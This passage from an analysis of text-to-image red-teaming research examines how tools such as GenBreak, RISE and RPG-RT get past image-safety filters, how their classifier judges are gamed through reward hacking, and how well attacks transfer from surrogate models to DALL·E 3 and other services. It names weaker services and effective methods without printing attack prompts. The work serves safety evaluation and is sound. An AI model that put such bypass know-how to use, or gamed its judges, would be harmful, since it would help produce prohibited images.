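| RPG-RT, DALL·E 3 | 17 of 33 prompts (52%) | 3 images from 990 requests (0.3%) |

The RPG-RT row exaggerates the fall because its first percentage is per prompt and its second is per image. Three images can come from at most three prompts, so the success rate per prompt fell from 52% to between 3% and 9%. Both of FGPI's figures are per prompt. Its success rate per image, as judged by Gemini, was 2.9%.

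Even on the fairer count, Gemini confirmed at most 3 of RPG-RT's 17 successes. RPG-RT's judge was NudeNet, which had a precision of 67% on the labelled DALL·E 3 images. On images from RPG-RT, which was trained to produce images that NudeNet flags, its precision was at most 18%, if Gemini was right about them. Gemini probably missed a few violations, but to explain a gap this large it would have to be far less accurate than the human labels indicate. A judge can therefore do well on a fixed set of images and still fail once a tool learns to exploit its errors, so testers need to check it again on the trained tool's images.

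Kharlapenko and colleagues had no usable FGPI code, so they built their own version from the published description. They also lacked the ten hand-picked prompts from RPG-RT's original evaluation and used 33 others. Their results show that the rewards can be badly wrong, but because of these differences they don't prove that the same share of the originally published successes was false.

Judging errors also don't explain every low score on DALL·E 3. Kharlapenko and colleagues reran SneakyPrompt and two other tools, which succeeded 92% to 100% of the time on older open models. On DALL·E 3, all three scored zero according to both their own judges and people. The judges had recorded no false successes, so the most likely cause is the service's stronger defences.

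### What a better reward achieved

The researchers then retrained the three tools, using Gemini to provide the reward. The rates below are the shares of images that Gemini scored at 0.7 or higher.

| Tool and system tested | Original reward | Gemini reward |
|---|---|---|
| CRT, researchers' own generator | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| FGPI, researchers' own generator | 2.9% | 8.3% |
| RPG-RT, DALL·E 3 | 0.3% | 1.7% |

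On the researchers' own generator, a language model with no training for the task scored 2.5%. Training with the original rewards had therefore barely helped FGPI and had made CRT worse. With the new reward, both tools beat the untrained model, so at least part of their earlier failure came from the judge rather than the search method.

However, Gemini both supplied the new reward and measured the improvement, so some of the gain could come from images that exploit Gemini's mistakes. The researchers do not report human-confirmed rates for these runs. CRT's increase is large enough that some of it is probably real. RPG-RT's rise to 1.7% is less convincing, since a modest number of false alarms could account for much of it.

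### GenBreak's evaluator

GenBreak also uses its toxicity score both as part of the reward and as the measure of success. For nudity, Wang and colleagues average the scores of NudeNet, LlavaGuard and MHSC. MHSC comes from the Unsafe Diffusion project, whose classifier agreed with people on 73.5% of images.

Wang and colleagues say they average the scores to prevent reward hacking, and for nudity the average does protect against it. The three scores must add up to more than 1.5 for their average to exceed the 0.5 threshold, and no classifier can give more than 1, so fooling one is not enough. GenBreak's nudity images also scored highly on all three. Their average toxicity of 0.805 on Stable Diffusion 2.1 is possible only if each classifier's own average was at least about 0.4, and the 0.904 on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium requires at least 0.7. The protection is much weaker for violence and hate,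 because LlavaGuard's verdict effectively decides whether the average exceeds the threshold.

A weak judge can lower a measured success rate as well as inflate it, and NudeNet's low recall may have lowered GenBreak's. If NudeNet gives a real violation a score of 0, the image counts as a success only if LlavaGuard flags it and MHSC scores it above 0.5.

The average can't correct mistakes that the classifiers share. If all three tend to misclassify the same kind of harmless picture as a violation, the reward will steer the tool towards that kind of picture, and the final measurement will count it as a success. OpenAI's grader can also make consistent mistakes, and having it judge each image ten times removes only some of the random variation.

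Other researchers have dealt with double use by adding a judge that was not used in the optimisation. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a defence that uses NudeNet to steer a generator away from nudity. Its developers acknowledged that measuring the result with NudeNet could introduce bias, so they also scored the images with a Falconsai classifier. The two classifiers disagreed on some results, but the defence still did better than the alternatives.

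For violence, the same developers compared GPT-4o's scores with those of an older classifier across many models and settings, and found a correlation of 0.943. This is good evidence that the two judges rank the models similarly. It doesn't show that either gives the right rate, since two judges would correlate perfectly even if one always reported exactly twice as many violations as the other.

A second judge is useful only while nobody trains against it. In the rerun of CRT, the judge that measured 100% success was also a Falconsai classifier, but CRT was trained against it.

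Wang and colleagues added a similar check of GenBreak in the later version of their paper. They had Grok 4 Fast, a model with no role in the training, score nudity images from two more commercial services, and GenBreak still did better than the other tools. This makes it less likely that GenBreak merely learned the quirks of its three classifiers. But Grok didn't score the images behind the 60.8% rate on Stable Diffusion 2.1. Grok is also an automatic judge, and nobody has reported its errors on these images.

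Kharlapenko and colleagues found that the success rates of earlier tools fall to nearly zero. This is a reason to distrust high success rates that no person has checked, including GenBreak's main rates. But it isn't evidence about GenBreak in particular, because they didn't cite or rerun it.

### When people disagree

Precision and recall treat the human labels as correct, but people disagree about many of these images. Researchers usually measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

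kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two people each label 10% of images as violations. If they chose at random, they would agree on 82% of the images, mostly by both calling an image harmless. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is 0.08 divided by 0.18, or about 0.44. When violations are uncommon, two people can agree on most images and still often disagree about which ones are violations.

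Kharlapenko and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two annotators. For nudity, it was between 0.46 and 0.57, depending on the service. For the other categories on DALL·E 3, it was 0.38 for self-injury, 0.37 for graphic violence, 0.34 for suicide and 0.24 for hate. Images are difficult to judge partly because their meaning depends on context. For example, a red liquid may look like blood until the viewer notices other objects that suggest a harmless explanation.

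The two annotators in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* reached a kappa of 0.786, but their task was easier because they only had to separate safe images from unsafe ones. Kharlapenko and colleagues' annotators also had to tell borderline images from explicit ones, with very little guidance.

When annotators disagree this much, a judge's measured errors partly reflect their disagreement. Gemini's precision for hate on DALL·E 3 was 47%, but a different group of annotators would probably have confirmed a different set of images. With a kappa of 0.24, even a careful person might score poorly against the majority view of three others.

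Human review therefore doesn't produce a single correct success rate for hate or suicide. Testers could show the uncertainty by publishing two rates, one for images that every annotator called explicit and one for images that at least one annotator did. For some categories, the gap between these rates might be larger than the difference between services.

### Correcting a rate for false alarms

Outside the nudity category, Kharlapenko and colleagues had too many flagged images for people to check them all. For most of these results, they labelled a sample to estimate the judge's precision and multiplied the measured success rate by that precision. For graphic violence on Nano Banana 2, the success rate measured with Gemini as the judge was 54.9% and Gemini's precision was 38%, which gives a *precision-adjusted rate* of 20.9%.

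Adjusting for the judge's precision can reverse a conclusion. With Gemini as the judge, graphic violence appeared easier to get from Nano Banana 2 than images of self-injury (54.9% against 50.5%). After adjustment, the rate for self-injury was 47.0%, more than twice the rate for graphic violence, because Gemini's precision was much higher for self-injury (93%) than for graphic violence.

The nudity results offer a way to test the method, because there the researchers also have a human count. For Nano Banana 2 and GPT-Image-2, multiplying Gemini's rate by its precision gives a result within one percentage point of the human-confirmed rate at both stages. For DALL·E 3 it gives 7.9% for the search stage, where people confirmed 5.16%, and 16.4% for the final stage, where they confirmed 13.33%. The method is reasonable for a rough estimate, but it can be off by half. (For Leonardo.ai, the adjusted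 rate and the published human-confirmed rate are both 40.1%. That figure has one decimal place where the others have two, so it may itself be an adjusted estimate.)

A more basic problem is that the adjustment removes false alarms but doesn't add back the violations the judge missed. To correct for both, a tester would also divide by recall. The last column below does this using the recall Kharlapenko and colleagues report.

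| Category and service | Gemini's rate | Adjusted for precision | Adjusted for precision and recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence, Nano Banana 2 | 54.9% | 20.9% | 28% |
| Self-injury, Nano Banana 2 | 50.5% | 47.0% | 81% |
| Hate, DALL·E 3 | 69.9% | 32.9% | 39% |
| Suicide, DALL·E 3 | 21.4% | 10.1% | 27% |

The last column is only a rough guide, because the recall figures come from small samples and apply to single images, whereas the success rates count prompts with three tries each. Still, for self-injury and suicide the estimate is higher than Gemini's original rate, because Gemini missed more violations than it wrongly flagged. Adjusting those two rates for precision alone may have made them less accurate.

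For hate and suicide on the two newer services, there isn't enough information to make this correction. One person labelled 60 images from each run, 30 that Gemini had scored between 0.5 and 0.6 and 30 that it had scored at 0.7 or above. Nobody labelled images with lower scores, so the reported recall leaves out any violations among them. In one of these samples the recall was 50%, meaning the annotator found as many violations in the lower group as in the upper one, so images in the higher-scoring group were no more likely to be violations.

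### Relabelling the stored images

The disagreement over judges is unusually easy to resolve if researchers have kept their images. Outside annotators could label a random selection from both GenBreak and RISE without knowing which tool or service produced each image or how the automatic judges scored it. *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* describes much of this procedure. Three annotators labelled the same random sample without seeing the model's name or the automatic scores, and the researchers published the rates of both kinds of error.

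Annotators could manageably check a sample of GenBreak's images by hand. Its rate of 60.8% for nudity on Stable Diffusion 2.1 represents 3,040 successful prompts. If annotators checked 400 of those images and confirmed 80%, the confirmed rate would be between about 46% and 51%, still far above that of any older tool on the same system. If they confirmed only 10%, GenBreak would have much the same problem as RPG-RT.

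The selection also has to include images the judge did not flag. If annotators examined 300 of these images, chosen at random, and found no violations, they could be fairly confident that fewer than about 1% of the unflagged images were violations.

Researchers could get part of the answer without sharing any images. Once White Circle releases its nudity criterion, as it plans to, Wang and colleagues could run Gemini with it on their stored images. Kharlapenko and colleagues could run GenBreak's classifiers on theirs. If the judges mostly agreed on GenBreak's images but not on RISE's, that would probably mean the older classifiers work on images from open models but fail on those from commercial services. If they disagreed on both sets, people would have to check GenBreak's images before relying on its success rates.

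## Whether results on a surrogate model hold for the real system

Better labels would show how many of GenBreak's images are real violations, but not whether its prompts work on other systems. GenBreak's main success rates come from Stable Diffusion models behind filters that Wang and colleagues chose. Those rates are relevant to a commercial service only if the prompts also work there.

The evidence on this seems to conflict. Many of GenBreak's prompts worked on commercial services, while Kharlapenko and colleagues found that tools with near-perfect scores on open models had no success against DALL·E 3. The choice of services probably explains much of the conflict, because at least one of the services where GenBreak succeeded is far more permissive than DALL·E 3.

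### Why tools train on a surrogate

GenBreak's reward needs a toxicity score even for blocked images, but a commercial service doesn't return those images. If the service blocks all eight prompts in a training group, none of them earns any reward for harm or evasion, and their rewards differ only in the terms for variety and readability. On a service where one prompt in 200 succeeds, about 96% of groups would contain no success. Training on those groups would teach the tool to write varied prompts but not how to get harmful images.

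Cost is another reason to use a surrogate. GenBreak's training settings imply roughly 64,000 images for each copy of the tool, compared with the 2,500 requests in RISE's search stage. At an assumed 4 cents an image, GenBreak's images would cost about $2,600 for one category of harm on one service. Kharlapenko and colleagues also run their larger experiments on their own generator, because commercial requests would otherwise be the main expense.

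Companies also keep their filters secret and update them often. A surrogate stays the same, so other researchers can repeat an experiment on it. But because the real filters are secret, outsiders can't check how closely a surrogate resembles the service it stands in for.

Researchers use "surrogate" in two other senses. In the title of *SurrogatePrompt*, a 2023 paper on getting past safety filters, it refers to substitute wording in a prompt. In Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good inputs to a process in few trials, a surrogate is a statistical model that predicts the results of untried inputs and is updated after each trial on the real process. GenBreak's surrogate is not updated with results from the commercial service, so nothing in the training would reveal a difference between the two.

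### GenBreak's prompts on commercial services

Wang and colleagues put the same three filters around Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Two are text classifiers, one for toxic language and one for sexual or otherwise unsuitable prompts. The third is Stable Diffusion's own safety checker, which examines the finished image. The researchers expected prompts that pass several different defences to be more likely to work on an unfamiliar service.

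The labelled images from Kharlapenko and colleagues, all of which had already passed a commercial service's own filters, give some idea of how good that image filter is. The safety checker flagged 73% of the explicit nudity from Leonardo.ai, but only 11% of that from DALL·E 3 and 5% of that from GPT-Image-2. It flagged none of the hateful images from DALL·E 3, and at most 15% of the graphically violent images from any of the three services it was tried on. GenBreak's surrogates therefore probably had very little image filtering for violence and hate, which may help to explain its success rates of 85% to 95% in those categories.

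For the transfer test, Wang and colleagues randomly sampled 100 prompts per category from those GenBreak had generated for the surrogates, and submitted each prompt once to each service. Leonardo.ai and fal.ai ran versions of FLUX.1, and stability.ai, which belongs to the developer of Stable Diffusion, ran Stable Image Core. The table gives the toxic bypass rate (TBR), with the surrogates' rates for comparison.

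| Category | Surrogates (2.1; 3 Medium) | Leonardo.ai | fal.ai | stability.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 60.8%; 80.7% | 70% | 30% | 47% |
| Violence | 89.7%; 89.5% | 67% | 80% | not reported |
| Hate | 84.6%; 95.0% | 65% | 75% | not reported |

For nudity, the prompts worked about as well on Leonardo.ai as in the surrogate tests, since their 70% success rate lies between the two surrogate rates. On fal.ai, their success rate fell by at least half. Even so, 30 successes in 100 single attempts is a serious result for a service that is supposed to block such images, provided the automatic judges classified them correctly. A keyword filter using the researchers' list of explicit words would have lowered these rates by only 3 to 9 percentage points, according to the figures for the later version of Wang and colleagues' paper.

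Part of the explanation may be that GenBreak's prompts are dependable. Wang and colleagues say that almost every image these prompts produced on the open models was harmful, whereas prompts from tools such as ART and SneakyPrompt often needed several tries. This makes a large difference when each prompt gets only one try. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that prompts alone may not be enough against the more advanced image filters in commercial systems.

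### When the surrogate misleads in the other direction

A tester who chose a tool for fal.ai based on results from a surrogate, the filtered Stable Diffusion 2.1, would have chosen the less effective one for hate. On the surrogate, GenBreak had a TBR of 84.6% and CRT (the curiosity-driven tool) had 2.9%. On fal.ai, CRT had 90% and GenBreak had 75%. The service blocked nothing in that test, so GenBreak's training to avoid filters gave it no advantage, and the judges more often scored the images from CRT's more explicit prompts as hateful.

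A surrogate can also make a service look safer than it is. The later version of the paper includes results for PGJ, an older tool that rewrites prohibited requests. Its TBR for violence was 4.8% on the surrogate Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 18.8% on the surrogate Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, but 36% on Leonardo.ai and 47% on fal.ai. A developer who tested PGJ only on Stable Diffusion 2.1 would have greatly underestimated the risk on both services.

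The filters can't account for all of this gap. PGJ's violence images on Stable Diffusion 2.1 had an average toxicity of 0.127 with blocked images included, so at most about a quarter can have scored above 0.5. Even without any filters, the rate on that surrogate would have been well below 47%. The generator on fal.ai must have been more likely to produce violent images from these prompts.

### How permissive the services were

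Leonardo.ai is the only service on which GenBreak and RISE both report results, and RISE's success rate for nudity there was about eight times its rate on DALL·E 3 at the same stage. The two papers' rates for Leonardo.ai aren't directly comparable, because the tools, judges and number of tries differed and the service may not have been running the same generator. Still, explicit images seem to have been easy to get from it in both tests. GenBreak's best result for nudity therefore came from an unusually permissive service.

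Wang and colleagues did not report a test on DALL·E 3 or any of OpenAI's newer models. They later added two services, Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5, with Grok as the judge. GenBreak's lead on these services is some evidence of transfer to more recent systems, but the researchers present the results as curves without stating a success rate.

### The same generator with a stricter filter

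Kharlapenko and colleagues tested the effect of filter strictness more directly on their own test generator, the open model FLUX.2-klein-9B with OpenAI's moderation tool as its filter. The filter scores each image for sexual content, and the system blocks images that score above a threshold. The researchers trained red-teaming tools with the threshold at 0.85, which lets most images through, then tested them at 0.05 without changing anything else about the system. The table gives the share of images that Gemini counted as successes.

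| Tool and source of its reward | Trained and tested at 0.85 | Trained at 0.85, tested at 0.05 | Trained and tested at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGPI, older judge | 2.9% | 0% | 0% |
| FGPI, Gemini | 8.3% | 0% | 0% |
| CRT, Gemini | 13.0% | 0% | 0% |

Suppose, for example, that a tool trained at a filter threshold of 0.85 finds 100 prompts for equally harmful images. The filter scores 98 of the images between 0.05 and 0.85 and the other two below 0.05. All 100 prompts earn the same reward for passing, so training doesn't push the tool toward more prompts like those two. When the threshold drops to 0.05, only those two still work.

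The falls in the table are real but easy to overstate, because the rates were low to begin with. FGPI's tests used 75 prompts with five rewrites each, or 375 images, and finding no successes among 375 is compatible with a true rate of almost 1%. When the researchers collected training data from seed prompts, 1,444 requests at the permissive threshold gave 51 successful images, while 1,550 at the strict threshold gave three, so the success rate fell by a factor of about 18. If FGPI's 8.3% success rate had fallen by the same factor, the test would have produced one or two successes on average, and none nearly one time in five.

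In the last column, tools trained directly on the strict system also scored 0%, so the permissive surrogate wasn't the only obstacle. FGPI had only three successful images from 1,550 requests to learn from. The experiment shows that a success rate can collapse when only a filter changes, but it doesn't show that training on the strict system would have made these tools succeed.

The strict system was not safe either. When RISE searched the same generator at a threshold of 0.05, 4.75% of its prompts succeeded, according to Gemini. A tester who relied on transfer from the permissive version would have recorded a 0% success rate and missed this weakness.

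### Similar difficulty, different weaknesses

A stricter surrogate seems like the obvious remedy. Kharlapenko and colleagues use the 0.05 setting as their main test generator because it is about as hard to attack as well-defended commercial systems. RISE's results support this. Its search-stage success rate, as judged by Gemini, was higher on the test generator than on GPT-Image-2 but lower than on Nano Banana 2.

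But a test generator can be as hard to attack as a real service without sharing its weaknesses. In a supplementary experiment, training the language model that writes RISE's prompts on results from the strict test generator raised its success rate there from 3.91% to 6.82%. On DALL·E 3, the success rate was 6.19% before training and 5.35% after. If the training had helped proportionally as much on DALL·E 3, the rate would have been close to 11%. The model had apparently learned something about the test generator that was of little use on DALL·E 3.

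This is one training run on one target, so it doesn't rule out useful transfer. An attempt to train a different prompt writer produced no improvement even on the test generator. Kharlapenko and colleagues also say that the general approaches RISE finds on one system can give a search on another a better starting point. Approaches found on a surrogate may carry over better than finished prompts or a trained model, because the new search can adapt them.

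### Older tools on DALL·E 3

The reruns of older tools show the gap between open models and a strict service most clearly. Kharlapenko and colleagues first confirmed that each tool still worked in its original setting, then tried it on DALL·E 3:

| Tool | Published rate, open model | Rerun, open model | Rerun, DALL·E 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| PGJ | 100% | 96% | 0% |
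| MACPrompt | 96% | 92% | 0% |

The researchers used the original code for SneakyPrompt, but they had to replace the language models in PGJ and MACPrompt with their own because current commercial models refuse to write the prompts these tools need. The replacements worked well on the open models, so they did not completely break the tools. They may still have been worse than the originals at the harder task of getting past DALL·E 3's filters.

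PGJ and MACPrompt are also among the tools with published double-digit success rates on DALL·E 3 itself. The zeros conflict with those earlier results on the same service, and a poor surrogate can't explain that. OpenAI may have changed the service, the earlier studies may have used a looser definition of success, or the reruns may have been weaker than the originals.

Kharlapenko and colleagues tested 2,048 of the prompts released from DREAM, a tool published in 2025, which avoided having to rebuild the tool themselves. All the prompts had been found on the old Stable Diffusion 1.5. On DALL·E 3, 0.8% succeeded according to Gemini, and on GPT-Image-2 none did. This is the most direct evidence that prompts found on an old, permissive generator are nearly useless against a strict service.

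Two other papers report better results. *JANUS* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool and reports that it also works on commercial models. Kharlapenko and colleagues built their own version, which got past the filter at 0.85 but failed at 0.05 and on DALL·E 3. They didn't have the original seed prompts and tried three substitute sets, so the seeds could explain the failure. *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that its rewritten prompts raised DALL·E 3's chance of producing sexual or otherwise unsuitable images from zero to more than 50%. That rate may include images that Kharlapenko and colleagues would call borderline, but it is still hard to reconcile with the idea that DALL·E 3 withstands every tool except RISE.

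### What explains the gap

Filter strictness has the best support, because the threshold experiment changed nothing else. But this doesn't mean services can be ranked from lenient to strict. GenBreak did much better on Leonardo.ai than on fal.ai for nudity, but better on fal.ai for violence and hate. A surrogate with a single strictness level could not have predicted both results.

The generator also affects whether results carry over, as PGJ's violence results show. But using a surrogate from the same developer as the real system does not seem to make much difference. GenBreak trained on models from the company behind stability.ai, yet its success rate for nudity was higher on Leonardo.ai's version of FLUX.1 than on stability.ai. This comparison is only suggestive, because the services' filters also differ. DALL·E 3 and GPT-Image-2 also have their own safety training, which adding filters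 to an open model does not reproduce.

Weak judges could have inflated GenBreak's success rates on commercial generators. They can't explain why the three older tools scored zero on DALL·E 3. They also can't explain the threshold results, because Gemini scored the images at both settings.

The effect of the test dates is harder to separate from the other differences. Wang and colleagues had tested their first three services by June 2025, more than a year before the RISE paper appeared, and companies may have tightened their filters since then. Kharlapenko and colleagues say that services often block human-written prompts that used to work. Age alone is unlikely to explain the zero for MACPrompt, because its paper came out only in January 2026. But a service can change its filters within weeks, and nobody has published a rerun of the same GenBreak prompts on the same services.

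### What success and failure prove

A successful attack on a surrogate proves that the surrogate has a flaw. This is useful to anyone who runs the same open model and filters, because the surrogate is their target system. The same prompt may or may not work on another service, and someone has to try it there to find out.

If a prompt developed on a surrogate produces a confirmed violation on the real service, the service has a flaw, however poor the surrogate was. The success rate is less informative. GenBreak's 30% success rate on fal.ai was measured with prompts chosen because they had succeeded elsewhere, and a tool trained on fal.ai itself might have done better.

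A failed transfer proves much less than a successful one, because the service may be safe, the surrogate may have been unlike it, or the tool may have been weak. Three older tools scored zero on DALL·E 3, but RISE still got explicit images from it, so the zeros did not show that the service was safe.

A failed attack is stronger evidence of safety when the same test usually succeeds on unsafe systems. Suppose half of all services have a serious weakness, and a transfer test would reveal it in 30% of those. A service that passes then has about a 59% chance of having no serious weakness, up from 50% before the test. If the test would reveal the weakness in 95% of unsafe services, that chance rises to about 95%. Testers rarely know this detection rate, but they can begin to estimate it by running the same tool on services where another method has already found violations.

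### An experiment that could settle it

The published comparisons change several things at once. A better experiment would use two open generators with the same filters at four thresholds, from permissive to strict. Researchers would train a copy of one tool on each version, save a fixed set of prompts from each copy, and submit every set to all eight surrogates and several commercial services within a few days. The same judge would score all the images, and people who didn't know their source would check a sample. The possible causes would leave different patterns:

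| Main cause | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Filter strictness | Success falls as the threshold tightens, by similar amounts on both generators |
| Differences between generators | The same prompts do much better on one generator than the other at the same threshold |
| Weak judges | People reject a much larger share of the flagged images from commercial services |
| Changes over time | The same prompts do worse on a service months later but just as well on the surrogates |

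The experiment would also need a direct search on each service with a tool such as RISE. If the direct search succeeded where the transferred prompts had failed, the service would be unsafe and the transfer test would have missed it. If both failed, that would be better evidence of safety, but not proof.

White Circle will soon release its test generator, and researchers will then be able to adjust its threshold. Wang and colleagues could reuse their stored prompts. The most useful result would be a surrogate that predicts whether new prompts will succeed on a commercial service. Researchers could test for this by adjusting the thresholds until the surrogate matched the service on half the prompts, then checking whether it also matched on the other half.

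Developers don't need a surrogate to test their own services. OpenAI, for example, can already see the images behind blocked requests, which must be used to calculate GenBreak's reward and aren't available to outsiders. OpenAI could train a tool like GenBreak on the real system, with the filters its users face, and publish the success rate.

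## What a success rate counts, and when two rates can be compared

Even a success rate from the real system is hard to interpret without knowing what the testers counted. Changing only the number of images per prompt can move the rate from 5% to 34%. The rate also depends on the sample size, the search effort, the starting prompts and the service's settings, and published tests differ in all of these.

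### Tries per prompt

Suppose that each image has a 5% chance of being a violation, and that a prompt succeeds if any of its images is one. If the tries are independent:

success rate within *k* tries = 1 − (1 − chance per image)ᵏ

If each try independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 5% with one try, 14.3% with three and 33.7% with eight. GenBreak's tests allow one try and RISE's allow three, while the headline rate for JANUS counts success within eight.

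Some tests allow many more tries per prompt. When Kharlapenko and colleagues reran RPG-RT on DALL·E 3, the tool made 30 requests for each of 33 starting prompts, and its own judge counted 17 of the 33 (52%) as successes. If the 30 tries were independent, a 2.4% chance of success per image would be enough to produce that rate.

The formula assumes that every prompt is equally likely to work, which real prompts aren't. A filter that always gives the same text the same verdict will block a prompt on the eighth try if it blocked it on the first. Other prompts may pass every time but rarely lead the generator to draw anything explicit. The three sets of prompts below are invented, and all have the same average chance per image:

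| Set of prompts | One try | Three tries | Eight tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt has a 5% chance | 5% | 14.3% | 33.7% |
| One prompt in ten has a 50% chance, the rest have none | 5% | 8.8% | 10.0% |
| One prompt in twenty always works, the rest never do | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The formula therefore gives the highest rate that extra tries could produce from a given average.

The effect is visible in results from Zheng and colleagues. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, JANUS succeeded with 12.4% of prompts on one try, 30.8% within four and 43.2% within eight. Starting from 12.4%, the formula predicts 41% within four tries and 65% within eight. The prompt filter explains little of this gap, since it passed 94% of the prompts. Some of the prompts that passed must have worked much more often than others.

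Extra tries can also change which tool looks better. In the same test, SneakyPrompt and PGJ each succeeded about 5.4% of the time on one try, but within eight tries SneakyPrompt reached 11.2% and PGJ 17.2%. On DALL·E 3, JANUS had no successes on one try and 3.39% within eight, so a tester who allowed only one try would have concluded that it didn't work there.

Publishing several rates helps readers compare tests. JANUS succeeded with 1.33% of prompts on DALL·E 3 within four tries, so its rate within three tries was at most 1.33%. Readers can compare this limit with RISE's three-try rates without assuming that the tries are independent.

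However, the JANUS rates don't all follow from their stated definition. Zheng and colleagues define the overall rate as the share of prompts that pass the text filter multiplied by the share of those that succeed at the image stage. For QFA, the strongest older tool in the comparison, that gives 10.6% (37.0% of 28.65%), but the published rate within eight tries is 25.3%. Either JANUS's lead over QFA is much larger than reported, or at least one of the figures behind the 25.3% is wrong.

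The same problem occurs in tests of language models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study that reported success rates of 89% for one attack on the chatbot Llama 2 and 31% for another. The study used 392 replies per request for the first attack, any of which could count as a success, and one reply per request for the second. If each reply had a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 would be harmful about 98% of the time, so the two rates could not show which attack was more effective.

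Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 unmodified requests to a version of Llama 2, 50 times each, with the randomness of its replies turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. An earlier study of 17 specialised attacks, which allowed about as many tries, had reported a success rate of 88% for the best attack on this model and less than 60% for most of the others. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough. Still, a tool that gets 50 tries should have to do better than repeating a plain request as many times.

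### Sampling error

If 30 of 100 prompts succeed, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard estimate of the true rates compatible with a result, runs from about 22% to 40%. GenBreak used 100 prompts per category in its commercial tests, which is enough to show that a service often fails but not to rank similar results. On Leonardo.ai, for example, its success rates were 70% for nudity, 67% for violence and 65% for hate, but the order could easily have been different.

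A test with zero successes does not rule out a low success rate. If the true rate were 3%, 100 independent prompts would still all fail about 5% of the time. In general, zero successes in *n* prompts are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 ÷ *n*.

Some results that seem to conflict are compatible. Kharlapenko and colleagues found that SneakyPrompt never succeeded on DALL·E 3, while Zheng and colleagues found that it succeeded 0.72% of the time within eight tries. The first result came from about 200 prompts, so it is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.5%. The two teams used different judges and numbers of tries, but both found that SneakyPrompt hardly ever works on DALL·E 3.

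The results for JANUS are harder to compare. Kharlapenko and colleagues tried their own version of it on DALL·E 3 with three sets of 40 seed prompts and had no success. Zheng and colleagues report two success rates for the full tool on DALL·E 3 within eight tries, 3.39% in their main results and 1.39% in an ablation. If the 120 prompts were independent, the chance of all 120 failing would be about 19% at a true rate of 1.39% and less than 2% at 3.39%. The failed rerun is therefore some evidence against the higher rate but almost none against the lower one.

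These calculations treat each prompt as a separate piece of evidence. As Kharlapenko and colleagues point out, an interval for RISE has to use the number of prompts, not images. For the final stage, using the 1,500 requests instead of the roughly 500 prompts would make the interval about 40% too narrow.

Similar prompts cause the same problem less obviously. In the rerun of FGPI with its original reward, about 11 of the 375 images counted as successes, but they came from only five of the 75 prompts. If the successes had been spread randomly across the prompts, about ten prompts would have had at least one.

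Statisticians adjust for this by estimating how many independent prompts the sample is worth:

effective number of prompts = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of prompts, *m* is the number in each group of similar prompts, and *ρ* is how strongly results within a group agree, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (always). If 100 prompts consist of 20 groups of five and *ρ* is 0.5, they provide about as much information as 33 independent prompts. The interval around a 30% success rate then widens from 22–40% to about 17–47%, and even with zero successes, the true rate could be as high as about 9%.

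GenBreak's main tests are large enough that this correction makes little difference. Even if all ten prompts from each of the 500 seeds succeeded or failed together, the sampling error around the 60.8% nudity rate would be only about 4 percentage points either way. That margin accounts only for the choice of prompts. The rate comes from one trained copy of the tool, and another training run might have produced a better or worse one.

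### Search effort

RISE's final-stage success rates were measured after a search of up to 2,500 requests to the same service, so they apply to an attacker who has already learned what works there. A test of the tool's first few prompts would have measured how the service responds to an attacker who knows nothing about it.

Counting requests per success is one way to include the effort of searching. Over both stages, RISE made about 4,000 requests to DALL·E 3 and found roughly 110 prompts with human-confirmed violations, or one for every 36 requests. On GPT-Image-2 it found about 29, or one for every 140. A company could compare these figures with the number of suspicious requests it allows before suspending an account.

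The same calculation would make GenBreak look better than it should. Wang and colleagues sent each commercial service only 100 finished prompts per category, but training one copy of the tool had already required generating roughly 64,000 images on a surrogate. Almost all of the effort therefore took place outside the commercial service. Requests to the target system and requests made elsewhere should be counted separately, because an account suspension can interrupt a search on the service but not one on a surrogate the attacker controls.

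Unequal numbers of requests also affect the comparison between RISE and the older tools. RPG-RT's run with its original reward made 990 requests to DALL·E 3, about a quarter of RISE's total. More requests might have narrowed the gap, though they would hardly have helped while the tool was training on a misleading reward. Kharlapenko and colleagues made a cleaner comparison on their own test generator by giving two versions of RISE the same 2,500 requests and the same judge. The standard version had a success rate of 3.67%, and a version that improved individual prompts instead of general approaches had 0.9%. The number of requests can't explain this gap, but its size is uncertain because each version ran only once.

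### Seed prompts

A tool's success can also come from its human-written seed prompts. Kharlapenko and colleagues found that RPG-RT's successful prompts mostly repeated or lightly recombined pieces of its seeds. On a scale where 1 means two texts have the same meaning, the mean similarity was 0.81 for RPG-RT and 0.54 for RISE, at about 5,000 requests each. When the researchers gave RPG-RT simpler seeds, whether more or less explicit than the originals, Gemini found no successes.

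The similarity scores probably exaggerate the difference between the tools, because RPG-RT started from 33 finished prompts, while RISE started from three short scene descriptions and had to generate the rest. The failure with simpler seeds is better evidence than the scores, because the success rate disappeared when only the seeds changed.

RISE also depends on human input. Its developers gave it a general starting instruction and guidance on what to explore. When they replaced the instruction with a minimal one and removed the guidance, the success rate on their test generator fell from 3.67% to 0.3%. In another set of runs, removing the scene descriptions reduced it from 2.87% to 0.20%. This input is less specific than a list of prompts already known to work, and harder for a company to block. But an attacker without it would presumably have a much lower success rate than those published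 for RISE.

Testers can measure how much the seeds contribute by submitting them unchanged, giving them as many tries as the tool gets. If the seeds succeed 8% of the time and the tool's prompts succeed 10% of the time, the tool has added only 2 percentage points.

### Versions and settings

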